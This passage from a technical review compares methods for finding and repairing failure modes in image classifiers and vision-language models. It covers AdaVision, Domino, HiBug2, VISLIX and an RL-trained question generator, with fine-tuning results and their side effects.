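Domino had far fewer images to work with than AdaVision, whose users could search billions. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs per class. At a failure rate of about 11 percent, ViT-H/14 would get five or six of them wrong, and Domino had to build five slices from those few errors. The result therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from having a person involved and how much comes from having more images. A version of AdaVision that searched only ImageNet would have helped to separate these effects.

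Other tests suggest that Domino's performance depends heavily on the dataset. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that all of the top ten images in Domino's slices belonged to a known problem group on Waterbirds, a dataset that deliberately pairs most birds with a typical background. On NICO++, which has more varied misleading associations, only about a quarter did.

The new test pictures came from LAION-5B, as did the pictures in which people had found the AdaVision topics, so a topic might fail because of something peculiar to that collection. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting another 50 pictures per topic from Google Images for the fine-tuning experiment. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3 percent of them, so most of the effect remained when the source changed. The team did not repeat this check for Domino's captions.

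The choice of topics favoured AdaVision too. For each class, Gao and colleagues took the five topics where the tester had found the most failures, so the 28.47 percent describes a session's best results, not a typical topic. Domino also kept its best five clusters, but could rank them only by the ImageNet errors.

Few people produced the AdaVision topics. One participant tested each of four classes, and one of the authors tested candles and wine bottles, with the same 20-minute limit. The author's two sessions supplied a third of the topics, and an author knows the tool unusually well. Only the overall averages are published, so we can't tell whether the author's topics failed more often than the others.

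Some of Domino's captions came close to what people found. For ResNet-50, the OFA variant produced "a lemon with a smiley face drawn on it", a phrase that also appears in a separate list of high-failure topics that Gao and colleagues found with AdaVision. Another caption described bananas and a pineapple on a kitchen counter, which is nearly the microwave bug. The clusters may therefore have been better than the average caption suggests.

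### What happens when people describe the slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* by having people write the descriptions. The researchers trained an object detection model on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on its errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and described the kind of picture on which the model seemed to do badly. Some groups were random errors, but the students did not know which ones.

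Johnson and colleagues then looked for other pictures that matched each description. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the object in general. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 51 percent were correct, including 73 percent of those for Domino's slices, 49 percent for PlaneSpot's and 35 percent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

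Domino did better here than in the AdaVision paper, which suggests that poor captions were part of the problem there. But the conditions were also easier, because the model was weaker and the images used for checking came from the same collection that Domino had searched.

People still made many mistakes. For most slices, at least one of the three students described a different group from the others. When a description matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 pictures, it was correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as for slices in general. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because slice discovery methods look for errors. Such a method may collect the few snowy stop signs that a model missed and leave out the many that it recognised. The person then sees a clear pattern of failures in snow, even though snow makes no difference to how well the model recognises stop signs.

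AdaVision's search can mislead people in the same way, but a tester can immediately fetch more images to check an idea. Some participants in Johnson and colleagues' study said they wanted to do this.

### What later methods automate

Newer methods automate more of this work with language models and models that can read images. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses Domino's order by describing the pictures before grouping them. It uses GPT to list properties that might cause errors, such as a cluttered background, and to label every picture by those properties. It then searches for combinations of labels on which the target model does badly, so every slice has a readable description made up of its labels.

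HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the evaluation set does not contain, much as GPT-3 suggests topics in AdaVision. No one has to describe the slices, but there can be too many to review easily. HiBug2 found 1,086 for a small classifier and only five kinds of bear, and a person still has to decide which matter for the product.

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to propose whole descriptions, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model scores how well each picture fits a description, and the program keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. This guards against some of the false patterns that Johnson and colleagues found. On a test set with slices defined by experts, 73 percent of the top ten pictures belonged to the right slice, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2. Zhang and colleagues expect larger-scale use to need closer cooperation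 with people, because the proposed descriptions may be incomplete.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) leaves more to the user. The tool clusters an object detector's errors and uses language and image models to explain them. Experts can then redraw the groups, correct the explanations, or type in their own ideas. In a study with six people who work on driving systems, one expert searched for snowy cars. The search returned 13 errors, and the detector found only 27 percent of the cars in the resulting group. Another expert spotted a cluster of errors involving people and horses that the tool had not marked as a slice.

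Some of VISLIX's explanations were wrong. One explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the detector had more likely found only part of the dog. Unlike AdaVision, VISLIX uses only images the developer already has, so it can't reveal failures that don't appear in them.

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the most automatic approach. It tests a model that answers questions about images, using a second model to write the questions and a third to judge the answers. The question writer is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a reward when it asks a valid question that the tested model gets wrong. The method is therefore adaptive, like AdaVision, but doesn't need a person to mark each result.

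After Jain and colleagues trained a question generator with reinforcement learning, 47.58 percent of its valid questions led to wrong answers, compared with 39.89 percent for the best method without reinforcement learning. When they removed the rewards for variety, the rate rose to 66.7 percent, but the questions became repetitive, often beginning with "How many". AdaVision's search can get stuck in a similar way.

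The only job left for people in this system was to check the automatic judge used for the final scores. In 75 percent of cases, they agreed with it on whether an answer was wrong. A substantial number of answers could therefore have been wrongly counted as failures, although people can also disagree with one another. Jain and colleagues did not try to repair the models.

### Fine-tuning on the failures

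Gao and colleagues tried to repair ViT-H/14 by fine-tuning it on 20 images from each of the 30 AdaVision topics (the *treatment topics*), or 600 images in total. To measure how much of any improvement came from extra pictures of the same objects, they fine-tuned a baseline copy on 600 LAION-5B images found with plain phrases such as "an image of banana". They ran each version three times and averaged the results.

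| Accuracy (%) | Before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment topics, new LAION-5B images | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Treatment topics, Google images | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Other failing topics in the same six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five other test sets, the six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Five other test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

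Accuracy on the treatment topics rose by 18.6 percentage points, but generic images alone produced 9.9 of those points, so more than half of the improvement did not require finding bugs. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they added 500 images to a bear classifier's training data. Images chosen with HiBug2 raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 83.9 percent, while randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7 percent.

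The remaining 8.7 points are the evidence for using AdaVision's images. The advantage was similar on the Google images, at 7.7 points, so the model had not just adjusted to LAION-5B. AdaVision's images also improved accuracy on 12 other failing topics in the same classes, such as hexagonal candles and curling brooms, by 13.7 points, compared with 4.6 for generic images.

The five other test sets are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that their pictures differ from ImageNet's in ways such as style or setting. One contains sketches. The six classes improved by 6 points on these sets, but generic images accounted for 4.1 of those points, so finding the bugs added little here.

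### Side effects and what remained broken

A model can improve on pictures of bananas just by answering "banana" more often. To check for this, Gao and colleagues tested 19 *control topics*, which resembled the treatment topics but had different correct labels. They paired bananas on kitchen countertops with microwaves in kitchens, and witches on brooms with witches beside cauldrons. If the model had learned to answer "banana" for every kitchen counter, its accuracy on the microwaves would have fallen.

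Accuracy on the control topics was 91.3 percent before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 91.9 percent according to the main results and 91.2 percent according to the appendix. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but neither suggests that fine-tuning meaningfully reduced accuracy on these topics.

ImageNet accuracy also stayed at 88.4 percent, but Gao and colleagues had chosen their training settings in early experiments partly because those settings did little damage to it. They warn that smaller models may be more prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training wipes out earlier learning. Such models might need some of the original data mixed in.

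After fine-tuning, ViT-H/14 still got 8.8 percent of the treatment images wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that its accuracy on them now exceeded its ImageNet average, but ImageNet's stricter labels lower that average. Before fine-tuning, the model had failed on only 1.33 percent of plain photographs of the same objects. Compared with that rate, the treatment topics as a group remained unusually hard, and some may still have been bugs.

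Nobody used AdaVision to look for new bugs in the repaired model. In AdaTest's experiments, a second round of testing revealed repairs that had overcorrected. The control topics are a partial substitute, but they cover only side effects that Gao and colleagues anticipated. The experiment also covered only six of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Fixing detection and captioning models takes more work than fixing classifiers. When a tester marks a banana picture as a classifier failure, the correct label is already known because the topic is bananas. For a failed stop sign picture or a bad caption, someone has to supply the correct box or a good caption before ordinary fine-tuning can begin. Gao and colleagues suggest that a training method that learns from wrong answers might avoid this step, but they did not try one.

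Later work on detectors avoided this problem by using a failure's description to find similar pictures in training data that already had boxes. Zhang and colleagues did this for bicycles partly hidden by people, and measured the detector with average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. Extra training on all the bicycle pictures raised the detector's score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.58, while giving more weight to the difficult ones raised it to 33.59. AdaVision's topics could be used the same way if the developer's labelled data contains enough pictures of the failure.
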